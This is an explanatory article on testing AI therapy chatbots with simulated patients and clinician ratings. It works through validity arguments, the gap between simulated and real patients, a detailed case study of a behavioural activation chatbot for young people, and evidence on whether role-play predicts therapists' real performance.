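# Testing AI Therapy Tools on Simulated Patients with Expert Review: What the Results Show About Real Care

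## What is being claimed when an AI therapy tool is tested without patients?

An AI therapy tool is a program that talks with people to assess or treat mental health problems. Most current ones are chatbots built on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce fluent replies from a huge body of text. Developers commonly test these tools on simulated patients before any real patient uses them. A simulated patient is either a person with a script or a second language model playing the patient. In expert review, clinicians then read or watch the sessions and rate how the tool performed. These ratings take the place of measuring what happened to patients.

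Medical schools used simulated patients long before chatbots existed. *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training* (Chaturvedi and Chandra, 2010) credits Barrows and Abrahamson with the first effective use of them, in a 1964 scheme for appraising students' neurological examinations. The usual form today is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which a student interviews someone playing a set case and examiners mark the interview against a fixed list. Organising actors takes money and staff, so schools also tried computer patients that students questioned through menus. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes how language models have revived that idea. Tests of therapy chatbots use the same arrangement, with the chatbot in place of the student.

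A student who passes the exam goes on to supervised work with real patients, where teachers can correct problems that the exam didn't reveal, but a chatbot may go straight to the public. So it matters a good deal exactly what the testers conclude from the exam.

### Who plays the patient

A trained actor learns a vignette, a short written clinical case, and performs it. An actor who can play the same case the same way each time is called a standardised patient, though some standardised patients have, or once had, the illness they portray. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) hired 15 professional patient actors to perform 100 cases for both a Google AI system and human doctors, and a separate panel of 20 physicians scored the consultations. Because some clinical signs cannot be acted, the researchers separated them from those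 an actor can produce, such as a change in movement or behaviour.

Clinicians can also play the patient and rate the chatbot themselves. Barabas, Novotny and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, recruited 20 junior doctors and psychologists at a Swiss psychiatric clinic. Each received a vignette of depression, psychosis or adjustment disorder (a strong reaction to a stressful event), asked ChatGPT for help as that patient, and then rated the chatbot.

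In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had 32 psychiatrists play patients and 15 others grade the transcripts. Their tool did intake interviews, the first meeting at which a clinician takes a history and forms a provisional diagnosis, and did not give therapy. They wanted psychiatrists to play the patients because the cases contained facts that a patient would disclose only to an interviewer who had built some trust and asked the right question, and a psychiatrist could judge at each turn whether the tool had done so. The drawback is that psychiatrists know how textbooks describe symptoms, and Schmidgall and colleagues concede that their players may have presented symptoms in overly structured patterns. Chaturvedi and Chandra had listed the same weakness of role-play sixteen years earlier.

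Lay volunteers are better stand-ins for the public in one respect, because they don't know which details a doctor needs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical vignettes and asked them to respond as though they had met the problem at home. Some had a chatbot to help them, and others used whatever they normally would. The volunteers had no illness to recover from, but the researchers scored their decisions about what was wrong and what to do about it. The design therefore directly measures part of what matters to a real patient, which a clinician's opinion of the transcript does not.

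The newest stand-in for a real patient is the LLM patient, a language model that is given a persona (a written history, with symptoms and a manner of speaking) and answers as that person. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) gathers 16 such simulators into one piece of software. Some rely on the persona alone, while others also track a hidden state that changes during the conversation. In Schmidgall and colleagues' simulator, the model first assesses how the interviewer has just behaved and updates the patient's mood (such as anxious, frustrated or apathetic) and candour (truthful, withholding or exaggerating). A second call to the model then writes the patient's reply in that state, so the same persona can answer a clumsy question differently from a kind one.

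Two of the main reasons researchers give for using simulated patients in place of real ones are ethics and cost. An untested chatbot could harm someone in a crisis, and Barabas and colleagues cite patient safety and privacy. An ethics board approved testing on LLM patients as an intermediate step for the chatbot in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026), which was meant for people as young as 14. In the comparison by Sabour and colleagues, a session of up to 15 turns cost between 5 and 15 US cents in model fees, whereas actors and psychiatrists must be paid for their time and are hard to recruit across many backgrounds.

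Simulated patients let testers compare tools on the same case. A real patient can have a first interview only once, but in the study by Schmidgall and colleagues each psychiatrist played the same patient for two versions of the tool, and an LLM patient can repeat a case any number of times. Testers also control the case, which is why Fairburn and Cooper (2011), in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, recommended role-play for examining human therapists. An examiner can choose scenarios that cover a treatment's core techniques and include both easy and difficult patients, while a real caseload depends on who seeks treatment.

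### Two replacements at once

These tests replace the patient with a simulation, and the patient's outcome (whether the person got better, stayed the same or came to harm) with a clinician's rating. When an actor or a language model plays the patient, relying on a rating is almost unavoidable because there is no real depression that could improve. Psychotherapy researchers have also used clinicians' ratings of sessions with real patients for decades.

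Fairburn and Cooper explain that patients' outcomes depend on how ill they are and what else is going wrong in their lives, as well as on the therapist's skill. They report that most of the variation in death rates between cardiac surgeons came from differences in the share of high-risk patients they treated. A therapist usually treats too few people for such differences to even out, so researchers rate recorded sessions against a scale of good practice instead.

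By one account, as of 2011 nobody had established that the usual therapy scales measured the right thing, or that a score above the pass mark meant a session was good enough to help. Raters also disagreed more than they should. One argument for using ratings anyway is that a therapist sees too few patients to be judged by their outcomes, but this is much weaker for a chatbot, which thousands of people could use in a month. Ratings appeal to chatbot researchers mainly because they can be collected before any patient has used the tool.

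A clinician's rating of a chatbot session is a surrogate endpoint, like blood pressure measured in place of strokes in a drug trial. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, recommends that trialists state their reason for using a surrogate and the evidence that it is valid for their own treatment, disease and population. Evidence that a rating scale is valid for human therapists treating adults may not apply to a chatbot talking with teenagers.

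### Kane's validity argument

The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed a general method for making such assumptions explicit, presented mainly in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Kane argues that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of test scores, not to the test itself. In *Validation of educational assessments* (2016), Cook and Hatala introduce this approach to medical educators and give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it often gives high readings in men without cancer and leads to needless biopsies, but it remains useful for monitoring a cancer that they have already diagnosed.

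Kane divides the path from a performance to a decision into four inferences. Each can fail separately.

| Inference | The step | Therapy example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From transcript to score | A clinician's 5 out of 6 for empathy captures how empathic the chatbot's replies were. |
| Generalisation | From these scores to other raters and runs | Another clinician, reading a fresh session on the same case, would give about the same score. |
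| Extrapolation | From simulated to real patients | A chatbot that does well with a simulated depressed patient would do well with a depressed person. |
| Implications | From result to decision | The result is a good enough reason to offer the chatbot to people on a waiting list. |

Cook and Hatala advise researchers to write these assumptions down before collecting data, identify the most doubtful ones and test those first. The evidence that is easiest to collect tends to fall in the upper rows of the table, and even there it is often thin. Schmidgall and colleagues had one psychiatrist grade each transcript, so they could not estimate how far another psychiatrist would have agreed. Results can also depend on which model plays the simulated person. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested an AI agent on retail tasks, changing the model that played the user while keeping the agent the same. The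 agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two of the simulated users. A therapy study with one LLM patient model and one rater per session could not detect variation between raters or between patient models.

Kane cites the rule that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, so good evidence at one point cannot make up for a weakness at another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that, with AI systems, separate teams often produce the evidence for separate links, and someone assembles the chain afterwards. Suppose one team shows that clinicians agree when they rate human therapists, and another shows that an LLM patient resembles adults with mild depression. A third team then uses both the scale and the simulator to test a chatbot for suicidal teenagers. Each link has some support, but the chain as a whole does not, because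 no study has validated the scale, the simulated patients and the chatbot together.

### The simulation gap and the review gap

Extrapolation, in the case of a therapy tool, bundles the two replacements together. "Would do well with a depressed person" could mean that clinicians would also rate those sessions highly, or that the person would recover. A little arithmetic separates the two. Let S stand for simulated patients and P for the real patients the tool is meant for. Let R be the expert rating of a session and Y the patient's outcome, expressed on the same scale as R. E means an average, so E_S[R] is the average rating over sessions with simulated patients, and E_P[Y] is the average outcome among real ones. A study of the kind described here measures E_S[R]. What a health service wants to know is E_P[Y]. The difference between them splits in two:

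E_S[R] − E_P[Y] = (E_S[R] − E_P[R]) + (E_P[R] − E_P[Y])

The equation holds for any values because E_P[R] is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. Epidemiologists use the same device. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* writes the total bias of an estimate as a sum of two parts by inserting a quantity that lies between the estimate and the truth.

The first bracket is the simulation gap, the difference between expert ratings of the tool with simulated patients and with real ones. The second is the review gap, the difference between expert ratings of real sessions and the outcomes of the patients in them. Both gaps depend on who the patients P are. A tool could have a small simulation gap for adults with mild anxiety and a large one for people with psychosis.

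In an example with invented numbers, researchers put ratings and outcomes on the same scale from 0 to 100. Clinicians give the chatbot an average of 80 with LLM patients, but would give it 68 with real patients, who wander off the subject and leave homework undone. The real patients' average outcome is 55. The study's figure therefore overstates the real outcome by 25 points, of which 12 are simulation gap and 13 are review gap. Better simulated patients could remove at most the 12, because the other 13 come from clinicians' beliefs about what a good session achieves.

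The gaps can also have opposite signs and cancel out. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the simulated patients are more hostile than real ones, so the chatbot scores 60 with them and 70 with real people, whose outcomes average 60. The simulation gap is −10 and the review gap is +10, so the total error is zero. Making the simulated patients more lifelike would then make the estimate less accurate.

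Calculating the review gap requires putting expert ratings and patient outcomes on the same scale. An empathy rating and a drop in a depression score have different units, so someone has to choose a rule for converting one to the other. The subtraction is most direct when raters predict the outcome itself, for instance by estimating how much the patient will improve. Otherwise, the size of the gap depends partly on the conversion rule, and it is safer to ask whether sessions with higher ratings tend to have better outcomes.

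### Three claims: a level, a ranking, a failure

How much the gaps matter depends on what the researchers want to claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks, distinguishes between inferring how large a model's error will be and inferring where the model ranks. A test of a therapy tool can also show that the tool can fail in a particular way.

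"The chatbot performs well" is a claim about absolute performance. To support it, we need to know that the gaps between simulated and real patients, and between expert ratings and actual benefit, are small or can be corrected for, in this tool and for patients like those who will use it. When a tool has been tested only on simulated patients, nobody has measured either gap, and there is reason not to assume they are small. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) summarises earlier work, which found that simulators in general are more cooperative and wordier than real users and less likely to leave. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on identical tasks and concluded that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator. Those people were not patients, so the study's figures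 are weak evidence about therapy, but the same reasoning applies.

"Version B beats version A" needs less, because errors common to both versions cancel. Write G_A and G_B for each version's total gap, the simulation gap plus the review gap. Then

E_P[Y_B] − E_P[Y_A] = (E_S[R_B] − E_S[R_A]) − (G_B − G_A)

The real lead is the measured lead minus the difference between the gaps. Suppose B scores 80 and A scores 72 with simulated patients (these numbers are again invented). If both gaps are 25 points, both scores are far too high, but B still leads by 8 points with real patients. If B's gap is 35 and A's is 25, B is 2 points worse. A ranking therefore holds despite large gaps as long as the gaps are similar, but it can be wrong if something inflates one version's score more than the other's.

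Schmidgall and colleagues tested a model before and after training. Both versions were run on the same 60 cases, once with psychiatrists playing the patients and once with LLM patients. An LLM judge, a language model that rates transcripts in place of a clinician, scored both sets from 0 to 1. Moving to LLM patients raised the untrained version's score by 0.10 and the trained version's by 0.23, so the trained version's lead grew from 0.21 to 0.34. The lead may have grown because the trained version had practised on the same simulator, but the two settings also used different interfaces, and the study could not separate the effects. The trained version stayed ahead in every clinical category, but its lead on individual cases in simulation had almost no correlation (0.09, where 1 would be perfect) with its lead in the psychiatrists' own ratings. The researchers concluded that simulated evaluation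 can rank models but cannot estimate how much better one is or identify the cases on which it is better.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on an easy test. The trained version took a median of 60 turns to interview the psychiatrists and the untrained one took 8, and versions that differ so much are easy to rank correctly. Two drafts of the same chatbot with slightly different instructions would be a harder test. The psychiatrists were also acting as patients, so the comparison shows how much two kinds of simulated patient differ from each other, but not how much either differs from a real one.

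To rank therapy tools, a test needs simulated patients that react differently to better and worse replies, however agreeable they are overall. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* separates this responsiveness from overall agreeableness. It found that when the assistant challenged the user's stated view, its main simulator changed its pushback far less than real users did, while three other simulators came closer. The ratings also have to change with patient outcomes when the treatment changes. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* explains that health economists who assess surrogate endpoints give the most weight to evidence from randomised trials that a treatment's effect on the surrogate goes with its effect on the outcome. They consider it weaker evidence that individual patients with better surrogate readings also fare better. For therapy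 chatbots, the stronger evidence would come from trials in which the version with higher ratings also helped people more.

The easiest claim to support is that a tool can make a particular mistake, because one transcript is enough to show it. For example, a simulated patient might mention a stock of pills and the chatbot might move on to sleep hygiene. This holds for real care only if a real patient could say something similar and the clinicians are right that the reply was a failure. Simulated patients don't have to resemble real ones as a group.

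Such a test cannot show how often a tool would fail with real patients. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote 256 cases to provoke unsafe behaviour, many with a crisis hidden behind an ordinary complaint. The trained version failed to send the patient to urgent care in 33 of them (12.9%), and the untrained version failed in 30.5%. Among real patients the rate could be far lower, because few people are so hard to read, or higher in some groups that hide distress in ways the case writers did not anticipate.

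## What does such a study look like, and what did one find?

In September 2026, Kuhlmeier and colleagues published a test of a chatbot they had built to give people aged 14 to 29 one session of behavioural activation, a treatment for depression. The study is a useful example because language models played all the patients, clinicians rated the transcripts on a scale designed for human therapists, and the researchers gave enough detail to show where the method fell short.

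### The treatment and the chatbot

Behavioural activation comes from behavioural theories of depression. Peipert (2024) summarises these as the idea that depressed people get less positive reinforcement, meaning rewarding experiences that make someone want to repeat an activity. Training material from the University of Washington (2025) describes a cycle in which people do fewer things they enjoy, feel worse, and then do even less. Avoiding an activity brings relief at first because it saves effort, so the avoidance continues. The therapist helps the patient notice how mood follows activity, plan rewarding things to do, and deal with whatever gets in the way.

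Behavioural activation is simple enough to teach to people who are not therapists. Richards, Ekers and colleagues (2016), in *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*, randomly assigned 440 English adults to either behavioural activation from junior mental health workers or cognitive behavioural therapy from qualified therapists. A year later both groups averaged 8.4 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27, down from about 17.5 at the start. The trial is good evidence for the treatment, but the behavioural activation patients had an average of 11.5 one-hour sessions, and the researchers considered eight the minimum for adequate treatment, so the results don't show that a single session with a chatbot would help.

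The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Its instructions, written in German, took it through seven phases in a fixed order: introduction, explanation of the treatment, finding activities, planning them, solving problems, choosing rewards, and closing. It had to print a marker for each phase to show its progress. The instructions also limited messages to 30 words and required the chatbot to refer users to emergency services if they disclosed suicidal thoughts. The team chose the fixed order because, in early trials with a freer conversation, the chatbot strayed from the protocol and responded inconsistently.

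### Building 48 patients

The researchers started with four vignettes from the training materials of a psychotherapy clinic at the University of Greifswald. They varied seven characteristics: severity of depression, age, gender, willingness to disclose personal information, openness to the chatbot's suggestions, dominance in conversation, and attitude to mental health chatbots. For each level of a characteristic, they added set phrases to the persona.

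Their published example is Kira, who is 29 and severely depressed. She has lost her job as a paralegal, her mother has developed Alzheimer's disease, and she lies awake for hours. She sometimes thinks about ending her life. The added phrases make her willing to share details, eager to try suggestions and inclined to steer the conversation, but critical of chatbots because she would rather see a human therapist.

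Three of the characteristics have three levels and four have two, which allows 432 combinations. The researchers drew 48, roughly balanced across the characteristics, because their clinicians had time to rate only that many sessions. They ran one session with each persona, so they could not tell how much a second session would have differed.

Before adding a persona to the pool, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the PHQ-9 as that patient. They replaced any persona whose score fell outside the range for its intended severity (20 to 27 for severe depression, for example). This is a sensible check that the description contains the right symptoms, but it doesn't test whether the model behaves like the patient in conversation. The model answered the questionnaire in a separate prompt, and a model can give a severely depressed person's answers on a form and still be cheerful and obliging in a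 chat.

GPT-4o then played both the chatbot and the patient. A script passed messages between them until the chatbot printed a stop marker or had gone through all seven phase markers, with a limit of 100 turns.

### The clinicians and their scale

Ten clinicians, two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees, rated the transcripts. On average they had less than four years of clinical experience, though all had used behavioural activation with young people. None had helped to develop the chatbot. Each clinician read three to six sessions, and each session had one rater.

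The clinicians knew they were reading conversations with a chatbot. The researchers told them that the patients were also artificial only in an interview after they had finished rating, so that knowing this would not affect their ratings of the treatment. This may not have fully worked, because the questionnaire asked how authentic each user seemed, which could easily have made the clinicians suspicious.

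The main measure was the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale (Q-BAS), which Sona Dimidjian and colleagues developed to assess treatment fidelity, or how closely a therapist follows the treatment protocol. The scale has a long and a short form, both provided in *Handouts and Forms for Behavioral Activation for Depression* by Martell, Dimidjian and Herman-Dunn. Kuhlmeier and colleagues adapted a 14-item version for chatbots. Each item covers one component of the treatment, such as assessing mood or planning activities. Raters score each item from 0 to 6, and 3 or more counts as satisfactory. Nobody has validated that threshold for chatbots, so the researchers used it only as a descriptive benchmark.

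The clinicians also gave one rating for the whole session, seven for general skills such as clarity and empathy, and two for the patient. The table gives the main results.

| What the clinicians rated | Average (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
| All 14 Q-BAS components | 4.03 |
| Assessing mood (highest component) | 5.42 |
| Planning activities | 4.98 |
| Encouraging the patient to observe links between activity and mood | 3.02 |
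| Explaining positive reinforcement (lowest component) | 2.92 |
| The session as a whole | 3.94 |
| Safety of the chatbot's messages | 5.90 |
| Clarity of the chatbot's messages | 5.56 |
| Rapport with the patient | 4.12 |
| Authenticity of the LLM patient | 2.75 |
| Difficulty of the LLM patient | 1.23 |

### What the chatbot did well and badly

Thirteen of the 14 components averaged above 3. The chatbot did best where the protocol sets out a definite procedure, such as assessing mood, which it did satisfactorily in 47 of the 48 sessions. It did worst at explaining positive reinforcement and at getting patients to observe how their mood changes with what they do, both of which are close to the central idea of the treatment. Patients who leave with a plan but don't know why it should help may have little reason to continue with it.

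Ratings for explaining positive reinforcement averaged 2.92 but varied widely. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual ratings lie from the average, was 2.30. Ratings spread evenly over the seven points of the scale would have a standard deviation of 2.0, so these must have clustered towards the two ends. The chatbot seems to have explained the idea well in some sessions and barely at all in others. Twenty-seven sessions reached the satisfactory mark and 21 did not. This looks like a problem with the instructions, and the researchers treated it as one. They propose replacing a general instruction to explain reinforcement with three steps, the last of which is to check that the patient has understood.

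In their written comments, the clinicians described a weakness that is harder to repair. They thought the chatbot accepted whatever the patient proposed without judging whether it was a good idea. In one session it agreed to an evening nap as an activity without asking whether that was suitable, although a nap could make things worse for someone who sleeps badly at night. It accepted the patient's ideas for rewards and solutions to problems in much the same way.

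Two sessions scored low on nearly every component, and in both the patient had led the conversation away from the treatment. One patient asked broad self-help questions about motivation, stress and social skills. The other kept asking what would happen if the suggestions didn't help. The chatbot answered each question and struggled to return to the treatment. Many real patients doubt that a treatment will work, and a human therapist would expect such questions.

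A test of single replies would probably have missed this. In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025) gave six language models and eight trainee therapists the same written therapy scenarios and asked how they would reply. Two licensed psychotherapists, who did not know which replies came from which group, rated the models higher for empathy both before and after the groups received training material on behavioural activation. But the fictional patients never responded, so the study did not test how either group would handle a sceptical patient.

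Kuhlmeier and colleagues also report that the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session. They checked this by searching the transcripts for their stopping criteria, which included markers the chatbot printed. Yet they write that the chatbot struggled to complete the treatment as intended in the two sessions that went off course. Perhaps it sometimes printed a marker for a phase but did little or nothing in that phase. Full completion does depend less on the raters' judgement, which is why the researchers describe it as one of their sturdier findings, but it relies on the chatbot's labels for its own work.

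### How much weight the 4.03 can bear

The average of 4.03 looks respectable beside the scores of human therapists. *Pilot evaluation on an adapted tele-behavioral activation to increase physical activity* (Rethorst, Trombello and colleagues, 2024) reports that licensed therapists who treated 15 depressed adults by video or telephone averaged 4.21 on a 14-item short form of the scale. The junior workers in the trial by Richards and colleagues averaged 55 out of 96 on another version, or about 3.4 out of 6, and their patients did as well as those who saw qualified therapists.

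The scores don't show that the chatbot is about as good as these people, who worked with real patients over many sessions and were judged by different raters. Kuhlmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't show how the chatbot compares with clinicians, because no human therapist delivered the same session to the same LLM patients.

The raters did not agree closely either. Each session had one rater, so the researchers could not tell whether a low score came from a poor session or a strict clinician. They later had another licensed therapist rate 18 of the sessions again. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that reflects the session rather than the rater or chance, was 0.55. With so few sessions the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from 0.15 (very poor agreement) to 0.80 (good). The two raters' Q-BAS averages for the same session differed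 by a mean of 0.68 points. The two psychotherapists who rated written replies for Napiwotzki and colleagues also reached 0.55 when they judged adherence, even though they had agreed beforehand on what each rating meant.

Random differences between raters largely even out over 48 sessions, so the gap between 5.42 for assessing mood and 2.92 for explaining reinforcement is almost certainly real. The count of 13 out of 14 components passing the threshold is much less certain, because the two weakest components lie only 0.08 below and 0.02 above it. A rough standard error for the lowest component is its standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of sessions, 2.30/√48, or about 0.33, so another set of raters could easily have passed both or failed both.

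Averaging the scores doesn't remove leniency that the raters share. All ten raters came from the Greifswald clinic or the research team's professional network. The licensed psychotherapists gave higher scores than the trainees (4.28 versus 3.55), but with so few raters the difference could be due to chance.

### Patients who were too easy

The ratings of the LLM patients matter as much as the ratings of the chatbot. The patients scored 2.75 for authenticity, slightly below the midpoint of the scale, and 1.23 for difficulty, close to the bottom. The clinicians found the life stories plausible but thought the patients went along with the chatbot too readily, especially when looking for enjoyable activities. One clinician remarked that real patients usually begin by saying "I don't know any activities".

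The scale rates the therapist, but a cooperative patient makes the therapist's job easier. Planning activities received the second-highest score of the 14 components, and it is much easier to plan activities with someone who gives a list when asked. Kuhlmeier and colleagues accept that the patients' cooperation may have inflated the scores, particularly for skills that involve adapting to the patient, but they did not measure by how much.

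The clinicians found most of the personas easy, even though about half were supposed to be closed to the chatbot's suggestions and about half were supposed to dislike mental health chatbots. Writing "resistant" into a persona evidently did not produce much resistance in the conversation, so the 48 descriptions were more varied than the behavior the chatbot had to handle.

The LLM patients with negative attitudes to chatbots may have been more lifelike. They scored 3.16 for authenticity, compared with 2.30 for those with positive attitudes. This difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they ran, so it is little more than a reason to run a larger test.

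Using GPT-4o as both therapist and patient may have made the conversations even easier. Two copies of the same model are likely to phrase things in compatible ways, and the researchers suspect this reduced misunderstanding, ambiguity and resistance. They can't say how large the effect was because they didn't try a different model as the patient.

### A safety score without a crisis

Safety received the highest rating in the study. Forty-four of the 48 sessions scored the maximum of 6, and none scored below 4. The clinicians raised no safety concerns in their comments.

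The researchers gave about a third of the personas severe depression with suicidal thoughts, yet no LLM patient explicitly mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm in any session. The chatbot was instructed to refer users to emergency services if they disclosed such thoughts, so it never used its crisis procedure. The 5.90 therefore shows only that the chatbot avoided alarming responses when patients disclosed nothing alarming.

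The clinicians couldn't have corrected for this because they saw only the transcripts, which left out any suicidal thoughts that were in a persona but never came up in the conversation. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found the problem by comparing the personas with what the patients said, a check that takes little effort in any study of this kind. For future tests, they recommend scripted patients who move from vague hopelessness to an explicit disclosure, so that testers can see whether and when the tool makes a referral.

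### What the researchers concluded, and what they withdrew

The study's conclusions became more cautious across its several versions, while the main results stayed almost the same. In an early preprint, Kuhlmeier (2025) described the LLM patients as moderately authentic and the approach as an effective way to evaluate mental health chatbots. In the abstract of *A Large Language Model-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression*, submitted to the journal in March 2026, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) concluded that such chatbots in general "can execute structured therapeutic protocols with satisfactory fidelity" while keeping their messages highly safe.

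The peer-reviewed version reports the same averages, 3.94 and 4.03, and the same 13 of 14 components. But its conclusion covers only this chatbot, in sessions with artificial users, as rated by clinicians. The researchers now say that readers should not generalise the findings to performance with human users. They also say that testing with LLM patients cannot establish safety when someone is in real distress, and that their simulated patients were not adequate stand-ins for difficult or emotionally complex people.

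In the final version, the researchers still go beyond the data when they write that the findings position the chatbot as a limited support tool and not a replacement for therapists. That may well be the right policy, but the ratings can't show whether it is, because the researchers didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist or test it in a supporting role.

Qualifications like these are easily lost in a summary. Two days after publication, the research group reported in a short news item, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *New Publication in JMIR Mental Health* (2026), that the chatbot delivered the treatment "reliably at a procedural level" but needed better clinical reasoning before tests with human users. The item mentions the artificial users but leaves out that clinicians found them easy and not very authentic, and that the crisis procedure went untested.

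The researchers found faults to repair before any depressed teenager used the chatbot. Besides the three-step explanation of reinforcement, they propose a fixed template for recording activities and mood, rules for questioning unsuitable rewards, and a way to acknowledge an off-topic question and then return to the plan. They present these as ideas to test, and suggest that developers rerun the same sessions after each change.

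Rerunning the sessions should be a good test of whether the chatbot's explanation of reinforcement has improved, since it fell short in 21 of 48. It would be a much weaker test of whether the chatbot had learned to return to the plan, because only two of the 48 patients seriously diverted it.

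## Do sessions with role-players predict how therapists do with real patients?

Kuhlmeier and colleagues couldn't tell how their chatbot would have scored with real patients, because none used it. Psychotherapy researchers have faced the same question about human therapists, who often train and take exams with role-players. They could test it directly by rating the same therapist with a role-player and with real patients.

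Much of the evidence comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for making a change, such as drinking less, and does not argue for it. Its founders, William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, define it as a "collaborative, person-centered form of guiding" that strengthens motivation (quoted in Sciacca, 2009, *Motivational Interviewing*).

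Raters usually score treatment fidelity on adherence, which is how far the therapist uses the techniques the method prescribes, and competence, which is how skilfully the therapist uses them. When Kuhlmeier and colleagues' chatbot agreed to the evening nap, it adhered to the protocol by planning an activity, but it was not very competent.

### The same clinicians in both settings

Decker and colleagues (2013) compared ratings of role-played and real sessions for 91 clinicians trained in motivational interviewing. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.05 to 0.27. Even at 0.27, the role-play ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in the real-session ratings (0.27 squared).

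The clinicians also looked more adherent in role-play. Decker and colleagues found that the clients differed too. Real clients arrived more motivated to change and went off topic more often, which would leave clinicians fewer chances to use techniques designed for people who are unsure about changing.

A study of cognitive behavioural therapy found a similar result. Liness, Beale and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating CBT Clinical Competence with Standardised Role Plays and Patient Therapy Sessions*, assessed 88 trainees at the start and end of a course and again a year later. Competence in role-play was only weakly related to competence with patients. Disagreement between raters can't explain much of this, because pairs of tutors agreed closely (ICCs of 0.81 to 0.93). On both measures, the trainees as a group improved to the pass mark and stayed there. Role-play could therefore show that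 the course had worked, but it was a poor guide to which trainees would do best with patients.

The link between role-plays and real sessions may be weak partly because of the real sessions. Imel, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) studied 826 sessions by 189 therapists. Adherence with standardised patients correlated with adherence with real ones at about 0.4 on average, with a range of 0.04 to 0.75. Ratings also varied much less between standardised patients than between real ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC) here measures how far a rating reflects the therapist rather than the particular patient or session. If therapists differ from one another equally in both settings, less variation between patients means a higher ICC, so one role-play predicts a therapist's next role-play better than one real session predicts the next real session.

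Two noisy measurements can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same skill. The highest correlation to expect, or ceiling, is the square root of the product of their ICCs. If, to use invented numbers, the ICC is 0.6 for a single role-play and 0.3 for a single real session, the ceiling is √(0.6 × 0.3), or 0.42, even if the therapists who do best in role-play are exactly the ones who do best in practice. Averaging four real sessions for each therapist would raise the second ICC to about 0.63 and the ceiling to 0.62. A correlation of 0.4 between single sessions could therefore reflect a strong link between skill in role-play and skill in practice. The correlations Decker and colleagues found look low even against a ceiling like this one.

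Some of the variation in a therapist's ratings across real patients also reflects the patients themselves rather than error. Imel, Baer and colleagues (2011) analysed a trial of a treatment that uses motivational interviewing for substance use. Adherence varied about as much across a single therapist's clients as it did across therapists. Clients' motivation at the start of a session, and the number of days on which they used drugs or alcohol during treatment, consistently predicted ratings of the therapist's adherence and competence.

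### Why clinicians score higher in role-play

The most detailed comparison comes from Swedish vets who advise dairy farmers on herd health. Bard, Forsberg and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ*, randomly assigned 36 vets to make their recordings either before or after training in motivational interviewing. Each vet did about three telephone role-plays with an actor and recorded about five consultations with farmers. Professional coders who did not know the vets' identities scored all the recordings.

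| What the coders measured | Role-play | Real farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the client's own reasons to change (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 1.58 |
| Treating the client as a partner (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.05 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.27 |
| Questions asked in 20 minutes | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| Attempts to seek collaboration in 20 minutes | 2.8 | 0.6 |

With farmers, the vets asked more questions and gave more information but tried far less often to involve the client in decisions. The drop of about one point on a five-point scale is large, and noise can't explain it, because noise weakens correlations but doesn't shift an average in one direction.

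Bard and colleagues offer several explanations. They had told the actors to begin undecided about the change, which is the situation motivational interviewing is meant for. Each role-play dealt with one health problem, while a farm visit could cover several and had distractions. The vets already knew their farmers and may have fallen back into the role of an expert giving instructions. They may also have shown empathy more deliberately when the exercise was clearly a test of communication. The role-plays were also by telephone and the real consultations in person, so the study can't separate these causes.

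Role-play predicted the vets' ranking in real consultations better than it predicted their scores. Bard and colleagues sorted 36 vets into four groups by training and skill, and only five fell into a different group in the real consultations. However, the 18 untrained vets were all rated poor in both settings and formed their own group, so only the 18 trained vets could change groups. Of these, 13 stayed in the same group, compared with about six expected by chance. The researchers also set lower thresholds for real consultations, because otherwise too few vets would have reached the upper groups. Role-play did help to identify the more skilled vets, but a pass mark based on role-play would not have been accurate for their work with farmers.

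The vets' role-play groups were also somewhat related to how real farmers responded. Farmers whose vets were in the highest group spoke in favour of change about 1.55 times as often as farmers with untrained vets. This is encouraging, but that group had only six vets, and farmers who speak in favour of change may not go on to make it.

*A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods for Adherence* (2022) concluded that role-play measured therapists' adherence to cognitive behavioural therapy with young people about as well as direct observation did, while therapists' own reports overstated it. In that trial, however, therapists acted out for a trained rater the techniques they had used in a session with a real patient, whereas Bard and colleagues' actors played characters written for the test.

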